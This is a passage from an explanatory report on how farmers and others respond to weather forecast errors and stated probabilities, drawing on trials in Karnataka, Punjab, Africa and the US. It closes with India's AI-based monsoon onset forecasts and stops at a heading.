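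After a correct forecast, growers picked the better village 87.5% of the time. After an incorrect one, that share was about 3 percentage points lower, and the average stake, normally 4.2 points, fell by 0.2–0.3 points.

These reactions were small, but they were mistakes if the stated odds were correct. A player who stakes s points on an event with probability p gains s × (2p − 1) on average, so whenever p is above 50% the best stake is five points, regardless of the last round's result. A cautious player might stake less, but would have no reason to change the stake after a miss. But growers could not check that the computer drew fairly, so a little suspicion after a failed 90% forecast was reasonable.

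In the second game, growers advised a farmer whether to irrigate before the coffee flowered, or whether to apply fertiliser before possible heavy rain. They responded to the odds, as farmers in Zimbabwe had when they bet on a wheel. Growers were 43–53 percentage points more likely to change their initial irrigation decision, made without a forecast, when the forecast chance of rain was 90% than when it was 10%. For fertiliser, the difference was 20–24 points.

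After the games, the growers bid for the real phone service, using the same method as in Telangana. They offered an average of 25.55 rupees a month, about 30 US cents. Surendra and colleagues found that growers who had experienced a false alarm in the games bid about 10% less. This looks like a clear error of judgement, because the computer's random draws carried no information about the real service. But a false alarm could also cost a player a few rupees, and that loss may explain part of the difference.

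### Fewer answered calls

Growers using the real service had much more at stake, and forecast errors affected them at random because the errors depended on the weather. Surendra and colleagues counted a forecast as a false alarm when it gave at least a 50% chance of rain and satellite data showed none over the five days.

After a correct forecast, growers answered 60.6% of the next calls. After a false alarm they answered 9.2 percentage points fewer, a drop of about 15%. Comparing each grower's calls only with the same grower's other calls gives a drop of 4.5 points (95% range 2.3 to 6.7), or about 7%. This estimate is safer because it removes lasting differences between growers. PxD's own summary, *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers*, also uses it, but gives it as "4.5%" where the paper has percentage points.

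The data cover more than 340,000 calls but far fewer independent errors, because everyone in each of the 21 squares received the same forecast and had much the same weather. The margins of error account for this. Satellite data can also show rain in a square when a farm there stayed dry, so the study missed some growers' false alarms, which would tend to make the measured reaction too small.

A false alarm also coincides with an unexpectedly dry spell, which could itself change how often growers answer the phone, since they might be out in the fields. The researchers adjust for rainfall, and older records from the advice service suggest that dry spells make growers want more information. In monsoon months between 2019 and 2022, growers called its hotline 29% more after an unusually dry week. Dry weather alone is therefore unlikely to explain the unanswered calls.

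Growers reacted less when some rain fell, but not as much as forecast, with a drop of 3.2 points, or 1.2 in the stricter calculation. This is some evidence that growers judged how wrong a forecast was instead of treating all errors alike.

Growers may answer the phone without relying on the forecast, so the team also surveyed about 600 of them by phone. Of those whose last forecast had been correct, 54% had relied on the service for a decision in the past month. After a false alarm, the share was 14.5 points lower (3 to 26). But the latest forecast covered only five days of that month, so some of the difference probably arose because recent disappointment affected how growers remembered the rest. Stated trust in the service was 3 points lower after a false alarm, which could easily be chance.

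Growers who stop answering the forecast calls seem to lose useful information. In a survey of 334 growers, 36.5% of those without forecasts correctly expected how much rain would fall over the next five days, and the share was 15 percentage points higher among those with forecasts, though this difference is only borderline significant.

### Probabilities did not soften the reaction

Growers who hear "a 70% chance of rain" have been told that it may stay dry, so a dry week should damage their trust less than it would after a definite prediction of rain. The researchers could test this because they had randomly assigned villages to receive forecasts that gave either probabilities or only an amount. After a false alarm, the share of calls that growers answered was 9.8 percentage points lower among those who received probabilities and 8.3 points lower among those who received only an amount.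 This difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the margins of error suggests that probabilities could have softened the reaction by up to about 3 points, but not by much more.

The test had two weaknesses. First, the introductory call told both groups that forecasts were no guarantee, so even the growers who heard only amounts knew the forecasts were uncertain. Second, most of the calls went out during the monsoon, when the stated chance of rain was probably high. A calibrated 95% forecast fails only one time in twenty, so a listener should be surprised when no rain follows. Stated probabilities could do more to protect trust in a service that often forecasts a 60% chance of rain.

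### Missed events

A missed event, in which rain falls although the forecast predicted none, harms a grower differently from a false alarm. Heavy rain may wash away fertiliser that the grower spread because the forecast was dry. After a false alarm, a grower who waited for the rain has lost time, and perhaps the chance to irrigate when the coffee needed it.

The share of calls that growers answered fell by 2.7 points after a missed event, but the drop was not statistically significant. The stricter calculation gave a statistically significant drop of 3.4 points (0.7 to 6.1). That range overlaps heavily with the range for false alarms, so the data do not show that either kind of error hurts trust more. There were few missed events because monsoon forecasts seldom predict five dry days. The service also ran for only a few months, so it provided little evidence about errors in the drier seasons,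 when growers harvest coffee and wait for it to flower.

### How early errors affect trust

Growers whose first five forecasts were all correct reacted less to later false alarms. A false alarm cut answered calls by 12.9 points among growers who had received an early incorrect forecast, and the drop was 4.6 points (36%) smaller among those who had not. Growers whose early forecasts were all correct were also 17 points more likely to say they trusted the service, but they were no more likely to have relied on it.

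But everyone in a square who joined at the same time received the same first five forecasts. The comparison is therefore between a few dozen groups, and the places with a clean start may have differed in other ways, such as in having more predictable weather. The 36% figure is less certain than the basic finding that people answer less after a false alarm.

Surendra and colleagues explain the importance of early errors with a simple model. It starts from the weighted average that Lybbert and colleagues used for the herders, in which trust is the weight a listener puts on the forecast, and adds a rule for how trust changes. After forecast number t:

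new trust = (1 − γ) × old trust + γ × a, where γ = θ/t

Here a is 1 if the forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong. The constant θ (theta) sets how strongly people react to each result. Because γ shrinks as t grows, the tenth forecast moves trust much less than the first. A second formula turns trust into the chance of answering the next call:

chance of answering = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (trust − 0.5)))

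The constant β (beta) sets how sharply the chance of answering rises as trust passes 0.5. The researchers illustrate the model with an initial trust of 0.5, θ = 0.2 and β = 10. For the first forecast γ is 0.2, so an error lowers trust to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of answering to about 27%. A correct forecast raises trust to 0.6 and the chance to 73%. The table compares two growers who differ only in whether that first forecast was correct. Every later forecast is correct for both.

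| Forecasts received | Trust, first one wrong | Chance of answering | Trust, first one right | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 27% | 0.60 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 40% | 0.64 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 60% | 0.69 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 72% | 0.73 | 91% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 89% | 0.80 | 95% |

By the fiftieth forecast, γ is 0.004, so an error after 49 correct forecasts only lowers trust from 0.803 to 0.800 and the chance of answering by about 0.1 percentage points.

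The researchers chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from the growers' behaviour, which was much less extreme. In the table, the two growers' chances of answering still differ by about 18 points after ten forecasts. In the real service, a false alarm on the first forecast lowered the share of later calls answered by only 1.1 points, and a missed event lowered it by 3.9. Later errors, however, mattered more than the model implies. In the model, an error on the tenth forecast, after nine correct ones, lowers the chance of answering by 1.3 points. The measured drop was 4.5 to 9.2 points, in data with about thirteen calls per grower. The model is probably right that early errors matter more than late ones, but these settings exaggerate the difference.

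It also treats every forecast as either right or wrong, which doesn't suit probabilities. A perfectly calibrated service that always gives a 60% chance of rain would count as wrong four times in ten, and trust in it would settle at about 0.6, although a listener should take its 60% at face value.

Surendra and colleagues recommend prioritizing accuracy when a service starts. This is sensible, but early accuracy is hard to guarantee, since a service that is right 92% of the time still has a 34% chance of at least one error in its first five forecasts. A provider could launch in a season when the weather is easy to predict, but the early successes would make the service look more accurate than it is for the rest of the year, and growers might rely on it too much.

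### Who reacts most

Growers with more to lose reacted more strongly to a false alarm. The drop in answered calls was 5.3 points larger for Arabica growers (Arabica is the more weather-sensitive kind of coffee), 3.0 points larger for those who disliked risk, and 1.6 points larger for those without working irrigation.

An error gives every grower the same information about the forecaster, so these differences do not mean that vulnerable growers learned more from it. They may need a more reliable forecast before acting on it is worthwhile, in which case the same loss of trust would lead more of them to stop listening. This is a problem for forecasting services, because the people who could gain most from a forecast may be the first to stop using it.

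Growers in blocks (the administrative areas below districts) with more variable rainfall reacted less, with a drop of 6.2 points, compared with 11.1 elsewhere. Surendra and colleagues suggest this is because forecasts are more valuable where the weather is changeable. People there may also be used to seeing predictions fail. The comparison involves only 11 blocks, which differ in many ways besides rainfall.

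### Calls that explained probability

After an early analysis of the games, PxD's *Customized Weather Forecasts for Improved Farmer Decision Making* argued that a forecast service should emphasise that its forecasts are probabilities. The team then tested this in the real service. From August to October 2024, growers in randomly chosen villages received an extra call every two weeks explaining that an 80% chance of rain means rain 8 times out of 10, and that forecasts would sometimes be wrong.

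The calls slightly weakened the link between wrong forecasts and unanswered forecast calls, by about 8%. But they also lowered the overall answer rate for forecast calls by about 3 percentage points. The paper estimates that they reduced answering at every error rate, from almost 8 percentage points for a grower whose forecasts were all correct to a fraction of a point for one whose forecasts were all wrong.

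The researchers blame the number of calls. Growers who got the explanations also answered fewer of the ordinary farming calls, which supports this. Repeated reminders of error may also have made growers more doubtful. In a small survey, those who had received the explanations were 8 points less likely to trust the forecasts they used. The result suggests that explanations should not be sent as separate messages, though a few extra words inside each forecast might do better.

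A video of about eight minutes, shown before the games, explained probability with everyday examples. Its effects were similarly modest. It raised the share of growers who understood test questions about probability from roughly 40% to 46%, but did not clearly improve their scores in the games.

### Sensible learning or mistake?

Someone who doesn't know how good a source is should react strongly to its first errors. Suppose a new listener thinks the service is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). A poor service makes errors five times as often, so one early error cuts the listener's confidence that the service is good from 50% to 17%. An early success raises it only to 64%. After ten correct forecasts, that confidence is 99.7%, and an error lowers it only to 98.6%.

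The growers' behaviour partly fits this. They reacted more to no rain at all than to a shortfall, and less when the service had started well. Many also had reason to be wary, since 91% of those in the games already received forecasts from other sources and only about a third trusted them.

The size of the reaction is harder to justify. Growers who had received five correct forecasts were still about 8 percentage points less likely to answer a call after a false alarm. In the example above, an error after five successes lowers the service's expected accuracy from 88% to 82%. A forecast that is right 82% of the time is usually still worth a short phone call. Some growers seem to have avoided a service that was still useful after seeing it make a mistake, as people can do with algorithms.

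Early errors can also count for too much. In the researchers' model, after fifty forecasts, an error on the first has lowered trust about 25 times as much as an error on the fiftieth, whereas a simple tally would weight them equally. If real people learn like this, they will underuse a service that begins badly long after its forecasts have proved good. The small but lasting effects of a wrong first forecast suggest that growers learn this way to some extent.

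Growers seem to have been right to listen less to the service after an early error, but they probably overreacted later. To separate the justified response from the overreaction exactly, researchers would need to ask each grower, before and after an error, how often they expected the service to be right.

### Road salt and stated probabilities

Stated probabilities have looked more useful in laboratory experiments than they did to the Karnataka service. In the experiments reported in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc 2012), students managed winter road maintenance. Each night a student saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend 1,000 dollars of play money on salt. An unsalted road cost 6,000 dollars if it froze, so by the cost-loss rule salting paid whenever the chance of freezing was above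 one in six. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc 2014) gives a fuller account.

Some students saw only a temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, or a recommendation on whether to salt. For students who got the more accurate forecasts first, the average forecast error rose halfway through from about 3 to 6.5 degrees Fahrenheit. The table shows how much worse these students did per night than the best possible policy.

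| Forecast shown | Loss per night, smaller errors | Loss per night, doubled errors | Average trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and percentage chance | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Students who saw probabilities made better decisions throughout, and their decisions worsened less when errors grew. This doesn't show that they were more forgiving, because they could also see that the risk had risen. When errors doubled, the chance of freezing rose to at least 26% every night, so students should always have salted, but those without probabilities saw the same temperatures as before.

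The results are more alike for trust, which is closer to what the Karnataka study measured. Students trusted forecasts with probabilities more on average, but when errors grew, that trust did not fall significantly less than trust in forecasts without them. The evidence that uncertainty estimates raise the starting level of trust is stronger than the evidence that they protect it from errors, though LeClerc describes them as a kind of insulation against distrust.

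The experiments also support the idea that early errors have lasting effects. Students who began with the less accurate forecasts later rated the better ones 2.4 out of 5 for trust, compared with 2.9 among students who saw the better ones first. They also made worse decisions, and seeing probabilities no longer gave them an advantage.

Students making a nightly choice over small sums are in a different position from coffee growers deciding whether to answer the phone. Education may matter less than expected, however. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that numerical probabilities also help people without higher education, and that people find a forecast more plausible when it includes uncertainty.

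### Tornado warnings and the price of fewer false alarms

A forecaster who warns only when danger is more likely will raise fewer false alarms but miss more events. American tornado forecasters face this trade-off. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of US tornado warnings over five years were false alarms.

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. Several studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates and found more casualties where the rates were higher. Trainor and colleagues cite an increase of 29–40% from their work. Such comparisons are suggestive, but places with many false alarms may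 also differ in housing, the time of day storms strike, or how hard tornadoes are to detect.

Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a warning and asked what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm rate helped predict whether residents took protective action, but did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. People also disagreed about what counted as a false alarm. Their behaviour may reflect a source's record even when they can't describe that record accurately, as with the Indian farmers whose investments followed the skill of local forecasts.

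The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters have raised their threshold for warnings. They now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, but Simmons saw merit in fewer false alarms. Whether the change saves lives depends on how many more people respond to each warning, the number researchers know least about.

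LeClerc tested the same trade-off with road salt, where salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Different groups received automatic advice to salt at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Even the correct 20% threshold produced false alarms 64% of the time, because salting is worthwhile even when freezing is unlikely. Students followed the advice most closely at 20% and 30%. At 10% there were too many false alarms, and at 40% the advice missed too many freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance.

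Adding the chance of freezing to the advice worked better, improving decisions by about $59 a night at the 20% threshold and making students more likely to follow the advice. All four groups had false-alarm rates between 53% and 68%, so the experiment provides little evidence about an adviser that is seldom wrong. It does suggest that an adviser that must often warn about unlikely dangers does better to give the odds than to hold back warnings to protect its reputation.

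## Pakistan and Africa: neighbours and extension agents as go-betweens

The coffee growers in Karnataka heard each forecast directly from the service that issued it. Many farmers instead hear forecasts from a neighbour, a radio presenter or an extension agent. These go-betweens can explain a forecast, change it, or leave out how certain it is. The best evidence on neighbours comes from a very large trial in Pakistan, and most of the evidence on extension agents comes from Africa.

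### Forecast calls to cotton growers in Punjab

PxD, which runs the Karnataka service, also advises cotton growers in Pakistan's Punjab province through automated calls. In 2022 it added forecasts of rain and of high and low temperatures two days ahead. Growers recognised the caller's number as the provincial agriculture department's. Rudder and Viviano (2024), in *Learning from Weather Forecasts and Short-Run Adaptation*, tested the service among nearly 400,000 growers in 35 tehsils, administrative areas comparable to US counties.

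The researchers expected growers to talk to each other, so they gave forecasts to 5–15% of growers in some tehsils and 35–65% in the others. They raised the share in every tehsil later in the season. Within each tehsil, they randomly chose who got forecasts and who got only the usual farming advice. Interviewers then phoned up to 400 growers a week to ask on which days they had irrigated, fertilised or sprayed. Irrigating on a rainy day wastes water, and rain can wash fertiliser and pesticide off the field.

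The table shows the share of growers who irrigated on days without rain.

| | Few growers in the tehsil got forecasts | Many growers in the tehsil got forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Grower got no forecast calls | 22% | 32% |
| Grower got forecast calls | 25% | 37% |

Living among many growers who got the forecast calls made a difference of 10 to 12 percentage points, compared with 3 to 5 for getting the calls directly. Growers who got no calls but had many informed neighbours did better than growers who got calls in a tehsil where few others got them. The pattern for fertiliser was similar. Where many growers got forecasts, those without calls were 30% more likely to avoid rain when applying it than their counterparts elsewhere, and those with calls were 40% more likely.

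A trial that compared growers only with others in the same tehsil would have missed most of this effect. Where many growers got forecasts, it would have found a gain of 5 points in irrigation instead of 15. The Telangana trial reduced this problem by assigning whole villages.

The estimate for neighbours is less secure than the number of growers suggests. It compares only 35 tehsils, so a few local storms could influence the result. Only 37% of the people the interviewers tried to reach completed the survey, and those who did were more likely than others to listen to PxD's calls. The 22% is also surprisingly low for a dry region, perhaps because the rainfall data counted even very light rain. However, the researchers chose these outcomes before seeing the results. Their registered plan, *Bundling Weather Forecasts and Agronomic Advisory for Farmers in Pakistan* (2022), listed the timing of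 inputs and the sharing of information, although they registered it in August, when the season was well under way.

### Relying on a forecast without hearing it

About 40% of growers passed on weather information anyway, and those who received the calls were 10 to 13 percentage points more likely to do so. Growers without calls were more likely to hear about the weather from other farmers if they lived where many people got forecasts. The paper's figures for this increase range from 8% to 14%. If half of all growers normally hear about the weather this way, that is an increase of 4 to 7 percentage points, which is less than the 10-point change in irrigation.

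More conversation therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. The conversations may have carried better forecasts than before, or growers may have copied neighbours they saw holding back water, which the researchers did not measure. A grower who copies a neighbour relies on the forecast without hearing it and cannot judge how good it is.

Growers who got the calls could compare the forecasts with the actual weather. The forecasts were right about rain on 79% of days on average, and on 61% in the worst tehsils. Where the share of correct days was 10% higher, growers listened to about 2–3% more of the messages, though by some other measures of accuracy, they listened less where the forecasts were better. Someone who hears the forecast from a neighbour, however, can't easily tell whether a mistake came from the forecaster or the neighbour.

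It is unclear whether following the forecasts paid. Growers who got the calls reported yields about 5% higher, but the estimate was imprecise. In tehsils where many growers got forecasts, estimated profits were lower than elsewhere, though this could easily be chance. There is better evidence that growers with calls in those tehsils spent more on inputs, by about 12%. Rudder and Viviano suggest that changing the timing of irrigation and spraying cost money. They also suspect that too many growers harvested at once and pushed prices down. Cotton prices in those tehsils were 1.6–3.8% lower, but that difference was uncertain too.

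The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), from a University of Chicago group that promotes such services, counts this trial among four that found gains of 5 to 141 dollars per farmer. The 2024 paper doesn't support that much confidence, because it shows that growers and their neighbours acted on the forecasts but not that they earned more as a result.

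### What people leave out when they retell a forecast

The Punjab trial did not record what neighbours told each other. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, studied retelling directly, in online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some participants heard a one-minute forecast about the economy, such as a prediction that house prices would rise, and recorded a voice message passing it on. The researchers varied both the prediction and how reliable it sounded, and paid people for faithful messages. Other participants then heard either the original or a retold version and reported what they believed.

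When a prediction was retold, it had 34% less influence on listeners' beliefs, and the information about its reliability had 91% less influence on how reliable they thought it was. Strong forecasts came to seem weaker and weak ones stronger, until listeners treated them almost alike. This also happened when the original forecast gave its certainty as a percentage.

The people who recorded the messages could say how reliable the forecast was when asked, and they considered its reliability as important as the prediction itself, but it did not come to mind while they were speaking. When a note on the recording screen reminded them to mention both, they mentioned the reliability as often as the prediction.

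These were not farmers discussing rain, and neighbours who talk every day can ask each other questions. But if retold forecasts lose the information about their reliability in the same way, the same message can cause both overreliance and underreliance. Suppose a service gives a 55% chance of rain half the time and 95% the other half, and neighbours retell both as "rain". Listeners learn from experience that "rain" comes true 75% of the time. One grower should postpone irrigation if the chance of rain is above 60%, so he postpones whenever he hears "rain", even at 55%, when he should irrigate. Another, whose crop suffers badly if water comes late, should postpone only above 80%, so she never postpones, even at 95%, when she should.

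Hearing one forecast from several people can also make it seem more certain than it is. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% to begin with, and a service forecasts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. A grower who hears that the service has forecast rain should raise their estimate to 63%. A grower who hears this from three neighbours and mistakes them for independent sources would raise it to 96%, although all three are repeating the same forecast. If that forecast is wrong, everyone in the village who relied on it will be wrong on the same day.

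### Rewording by agents and broadcasters

Researchers have seldom compared what extension agents and radio presenters tell farmers with the original forecast, so most of the evidence describes how organisations prepare their messages. In Zimbabwe in 1997, agents left out the odds to avoid confusing people. In Punjab, the odds were removed before the forecast reached anyone who could pass it on. Rudder and Viviano report that the calls gave no probabilities, and that the forecasting company and PxD set thresholds for when a call would announce rain.

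Whoever sets a threshold makes part of the farmer's decision in advance, and faces the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events as in tornado warnings. PxD knew this was a difficult choice. Its *Cottoning on* (2022), written before the launch, lists how to communicate probabilities as an open question.

The Met Office, Britain's weather service, describes a programme in Uganda that puts scientific forecasts into plainer language and then translates them into local languages. *Terms of Change*, a study of how Ugandan farmers talk about climate, describes linguists turning seasonal forecasts from 2005 and 2006 into a few sentences of Luganda for farmer groups. Translation needn't remove the uncertainty, because the Luganda verb *kusuubira*, "to expect", allows for the possibility that the event won't happen. But the word alone doesn't show how likely the event is.

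Go-betweens also add advice to the forecasts they pass on. In a Rwandan survey, 70% of farmers whom agents had trained to use forecasts said they now received more information that came with advice. Advice helps farmers who don't know what to do about heavy rain, but it can hide the forecast's uncertainty, because "do not irrigate tomorrow" sounds the same whether the chance of rain is 55% or 95%.

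PxD tried both approaches with about 2,000 wheat farmers before the cotton service began. Some received only a 48-hour forecast, and others also received irrigation recommendations. PxD planned to ask farmers which version they valued more, but farmers might prefer the one with advice even if it led to worse decisions. The Innovation Commission expects advice to increase the benefit of forecasts, but says researchers still need to test how to combine them.

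### PICSA: working through the rainfall record

Participatory Integrated Climate Services for Agriculture (PICSA) trains extension agents to help farmers make their own plans instead of giving them instructions. The University of Reading's *About PICSA*, written by the method's developers, describes three elements: local climate information; options for crops, livestock and other work; and tools for choosing between those options.

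The training ideally begins eight to twelve weeks before the rains. An agent and a group of farmers go through rainfall records from a nearby weather station to see how often the season suited a particular crop. For example, if 18 of the past 30 seasons lasted at least 120 days, a maize variety that needs 120 days would have had time to ripen in 60% of them. The farmers then compare the costs and likely returns of their options in a simple budget. When the seasonal forecast arrives, they review their plans.

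This order has an advantage over simply announcing the forecast. Farmers who have counted the good and bad years already have a baseline, so they can treat the forecast as a change in the odds. They have also worked out what each choice would cost, as the cost-loss rule requires.

PICSA has spread to more than 20 countries, but none of the evaluations below assigned it at random. All of them also rely on what farmers told interviewers, including about their harvests.

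| Evaluation | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 2019 | Farmers who had not taken part | Value of crops 24% higher, crop income 30% higher |
| Malawi, 2020 | Similar farmers in districts without PICSA | Maize yields 42–59% higher |
| Malawi, 2025 | None | 91% reported changing something |
| Zambia, 2025 | None | 83% reported changing something |
| Earlier surveys in several countries | None | 52–99% reported changing something |

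The 2025 figures come from the University of Reading's *PICSA in 2025*, which describes a survey of more than 500 trained farmers. The figures are weak evidence of PICSA's effect because the survey had no comparison group and farmers change their plans every year for many reasons. In the earlier Malawi study, 32% of farmers without PICSA had also changed something about their crops.

That study, *Supporting farmers dealing with climate change* (Abidoye, Aladysheva and colleagues, 2025), is the most careful of these evaluations. It compared 154 households of trained lead farmers, who are supposed to pass on what they learn, with 214 similar households in four districts that PICSA had not reached. The researchers used statistical matching to make the groups similar in characteristics such as schooling, housing and local climate. Training raised the share of farmers who used seasonal forecasts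 to plan their farming by 7 to 8 percentage points, from 2% in the comparison group, and the share who used forecasts to choose crop varieties by 18 to 22 points, from 18%.

These effects on forecast use are plausible, but the yield gain is too large for forecasts alone to explain. The gain was at least 824 kilograms per hectare, and the comparison group averaged 1,979. PICSA increased the share of farmers who changed something about their crops by at most 36 percentage points. If only those additional farmers benefited, their yields would have had to more than double on average. Other parts of the training, such as lessons on better varieties, probably helped, but the trained farmers may also have already been better farmers. Agents had picked them partly for their motivation, and the researchers had no record of their yields before the training.

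*Rwanda Climate Services for Agriculture* (Birachi, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) evaluated PICSA training and radio listeners' clubs across 1,525 households. Farmers with both the training and a club had crops worth 47% more than those with neither, and earned 56% more from them. However, people who join a club and attend training may be unusually keen. Differences between provinces could also account for some of the results, since Eastern province had 153 of the 395 households with only PICSA training but 2 of the 321 with only a club.

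### How far the training travels

PICSA's designers rely on trained people to teach others. In Malawi, experts from Reading trained 92 agents, who gave lead farmers a four-day course. The organisers had planned to train ordinary farmers as well, but instead asked the lead farmers to share what they had learned. The lead farmers reported sharing it with an average of 17 people outside their households.

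In Rwanda, 28% of farmers without PICSA training had received climate information from someone with training. The share was 42% among members of listeners' clubs and 22% among people in neither programme. UNDP's *Empowering Farmers with PICSA for Better Decision-Making* (2025), a promotional article about southern Zimbabwe, quotes lead farmer Sekai Chiora as saying that neighbours who missed the training relied on her for information.

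These findings show that information spreads, but not how much it changes along the way. Abidoye and colleagues warn that people lose important information as the chain gets longer, but they measured results only for the lead farmers. A rainfall chart may be passed on more accurately than a percentage, because the neighbour can look at it too. A study could test this by asking neighbours how likely they think a short season is, and comparing their answers with the chart.

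### One forecast, two senders

People also judge a forecast partly by who seems to have sent it. Imtiaz, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, Signal Quality, and Information Sources*, tested this with 1,010 households in Lahore. Every household received the same air-quality forecast by text message each day. For a random half, the message named Punjab's provincial environment department as the source, and for the others it named a local non-governmental organisation, the Pakistan Air Quality Initiative.

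After four months, the researchers asked people to predict both the next day's pollution and the forecast they would receive. The gap between the two answers showed how wrong they expected the forecast to be. It was 12% larger among people who thought the forecasts came from the government. The department had failed to publish its own readings for most of December 2022, during the smog season, so the larger gap wasn't necessarily due to prejudice.

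The lower opinion of government forecasts made little difference to behaviour. The two groups predicted the next day's pollution about equally well, took similar steps to avoid it, and were willing to pay similar amounts to keep the service. The average was 238 rupees for two more months, roughly the price of one month of basic mobile service. As with the East African herders, people's opinion of a source did not determine how much they relied on it. However, those whose predictions had been worst at the start improved less if they thought the government had sent the forecasts, so the source's name may matter more to people with the most to learn.

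Experience with a source mattered much more than its type. The researchers gave people money to donate to the two organisations. Before the forecasts began, most people split it equally, but by the end they gave about three-quarters to whichever organisation they believed had been sending them forecasts. A go-between can therefore earn goodwill for forecasts that someone else made. However, Lahore's residents didn't depend on the forecasts for their income, and a farmer who has lost a crop might judge the sender more harshly.

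### When a go-between helps

Go-betweens are most useful for explaining a forecast and fitting it to a particular farm. An agent can answer questions, knows which seed the local shop has, and can see that a field drains badly. The Zimbabwean workshops and PICSA suggest that farmers use forecasts more after such discussions. Recorded explanations worked much less well in Karnataka, where they made growers answer fewer calls.

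Farmers can also hold a person they know to account. *When farmers start calling for the weather forecast*, from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, describes Ugandan bean growers who phone their extension agents and radio presenters when a forecast is late. This works only if the go-between's interests match the farmer's. In Ceará, extension agents cited the forecast as a reason for turning farmers away.

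Cost is the main argument against sending every forecast through an agent. The Innovation Commission reports that a phone advice service in the Indian state of Odisha cost less than 20 cents per farmer a year once it reached 5 million people, and that texting a forecast in India can cost less than half a cent. In Zambia, 150 extension agents trained about 7,500 farmers in PICSA before the 2025–26 season, about 50 each. If a government waited for agents to reach everyone, most farmers would go without forecasts for years.

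Phones alone don't reach everyone either. In Malawi, only 14% of lead farmers in the PICSA districts were getting forecasts or farming advice by text message, and most still heard forecasts from their extension agents. Lead farmers also tend to be wealthier and better connected than their neighbours, so forecasts passed on through them may reach the poorest households last. Agents who consult a chatbot before answering add another step at which the uncertainty can be lost.

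Rudder and Viviano found that the benefit to neighbours levelled off once 50–70% of growers in a tehsil got forecasts. They recommend that a service with a limited budget cover more tehsils instead of calling everyone in a few. That makes sense if calls are expensive, but where a call costs very little, relying on neighbours to pass on the forecast saves almost nothing, and they may leave out its uncertainty. It seems better to send the forecast and its probability directly to everyone who has a phone, and use agents' limited time to explain what the probability means for local farms.

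The University of Reading is already testing a version of PICSA's app that gives Zambian farmers the climate records directly. Farmers who have the records can still ask an agent for help, and can also check whether the agent has left anything out.

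## India, 2025 and 2026: AI monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted 38.8 million farmers in 13 states a weekly forecast of when the monsoon would reach their area. PxD (2025), which designed the messages, calls this the largest targeted use of AI weather forecasts for farmers anywhere. The much smaller Telangana trial helped to motivate the programme, but in that trial an interviewer met farmers and showed them how often the forecast had been right. The farmers in 2025 got a text message instead, with a forecast from a new system.

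### A start that lasts

Farmers who sow after the first heavy rain of June can lose their seedlings if a dry spell follows. Aitken and colleagues therefore count the monsoon as started only when a five-day wet spell brings at least the usual local amount of rain and no ten-day period in the next 30 days brings less than 5 mm. In focus groups, farmers generally did not regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, so the researchers also ignore any date before the monsoon reaches Kerala.

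This definition suits the decision to sow, but it makes forecasting harder. To know on 1 June whether the monsoon will start by 15 June, a forecaster has to know whether the rain will hold until the middle of July. AI weather models cannot predict rain that far ahead.

### Turning two weather models into a probability

Researchers at the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth led the choice of models. The institute reports that they tested seven over nearly 60 monsoon seasons. NeuralGCM, from Google, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, did best. NeuralGCM combines the equations of atmospheric physics with parts that learn from past weather, while AIFS learns entirely from past data.

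The researchers used 30 slightly different runs of NeuralGCM for each forecast. If the monsoon starts next week in 24 of the 30 runs, the raw probability is 80%. Aitken and colleagues compared these raw probabilities with what had happened and found them overconfident. One likely reason is that all the runs share the same faults, so their results are closer to each other than to the actual weather.

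A statistical correction can make overconfident probabilities match past frequencies, but it adds no information about the coming season. Even after this correction, NeuralGCM did worse on some measures at longer lead times than a model that used no weather forecast.

That simpler model, called "evolving expectations", represents what an observant farmer already knows. It starts from 124 years of rain-gauge records, which give the chance of onset on each date at a given place. Until onset occurs, the model discards dates as they pass and scales up the chances for the remaining dates so that they total 100%. This raises the 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June to 42% in a region where the monsoon has not arrived by that date. The two figures imply that the monsoon is this late in about one year in five (0.09 ÷ 0.42 = 0.21).

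In the last step, a regression combines all three sources into probabilities that add up to 100% across five outcomes: onset in the first, second, third or fourth week from now, or later. For each of the four weeks, it uses the calendar chance from the simpler model and the wettest five days and driest ten days that each AI model predicts. It bases the weight of each input on past seasons, so an AI model's prediction can count for a lot next week and for little four weeks ahead.

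The blend also assigns a higher chance of onset to a predicted wet spell at a time of year when wet spells usually last. Suppose the AI models are three times as likely to predict a wet spell before a true onset as at other times. Such a prediction would raise a calendar chance of 10% to 25%, and a calendar chance of 42% to about 68%. The real regression is more complicated, but this is roughly how it compensates for the AI models' inability to predict the dry spell that may follow.

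### How good the forecasts were

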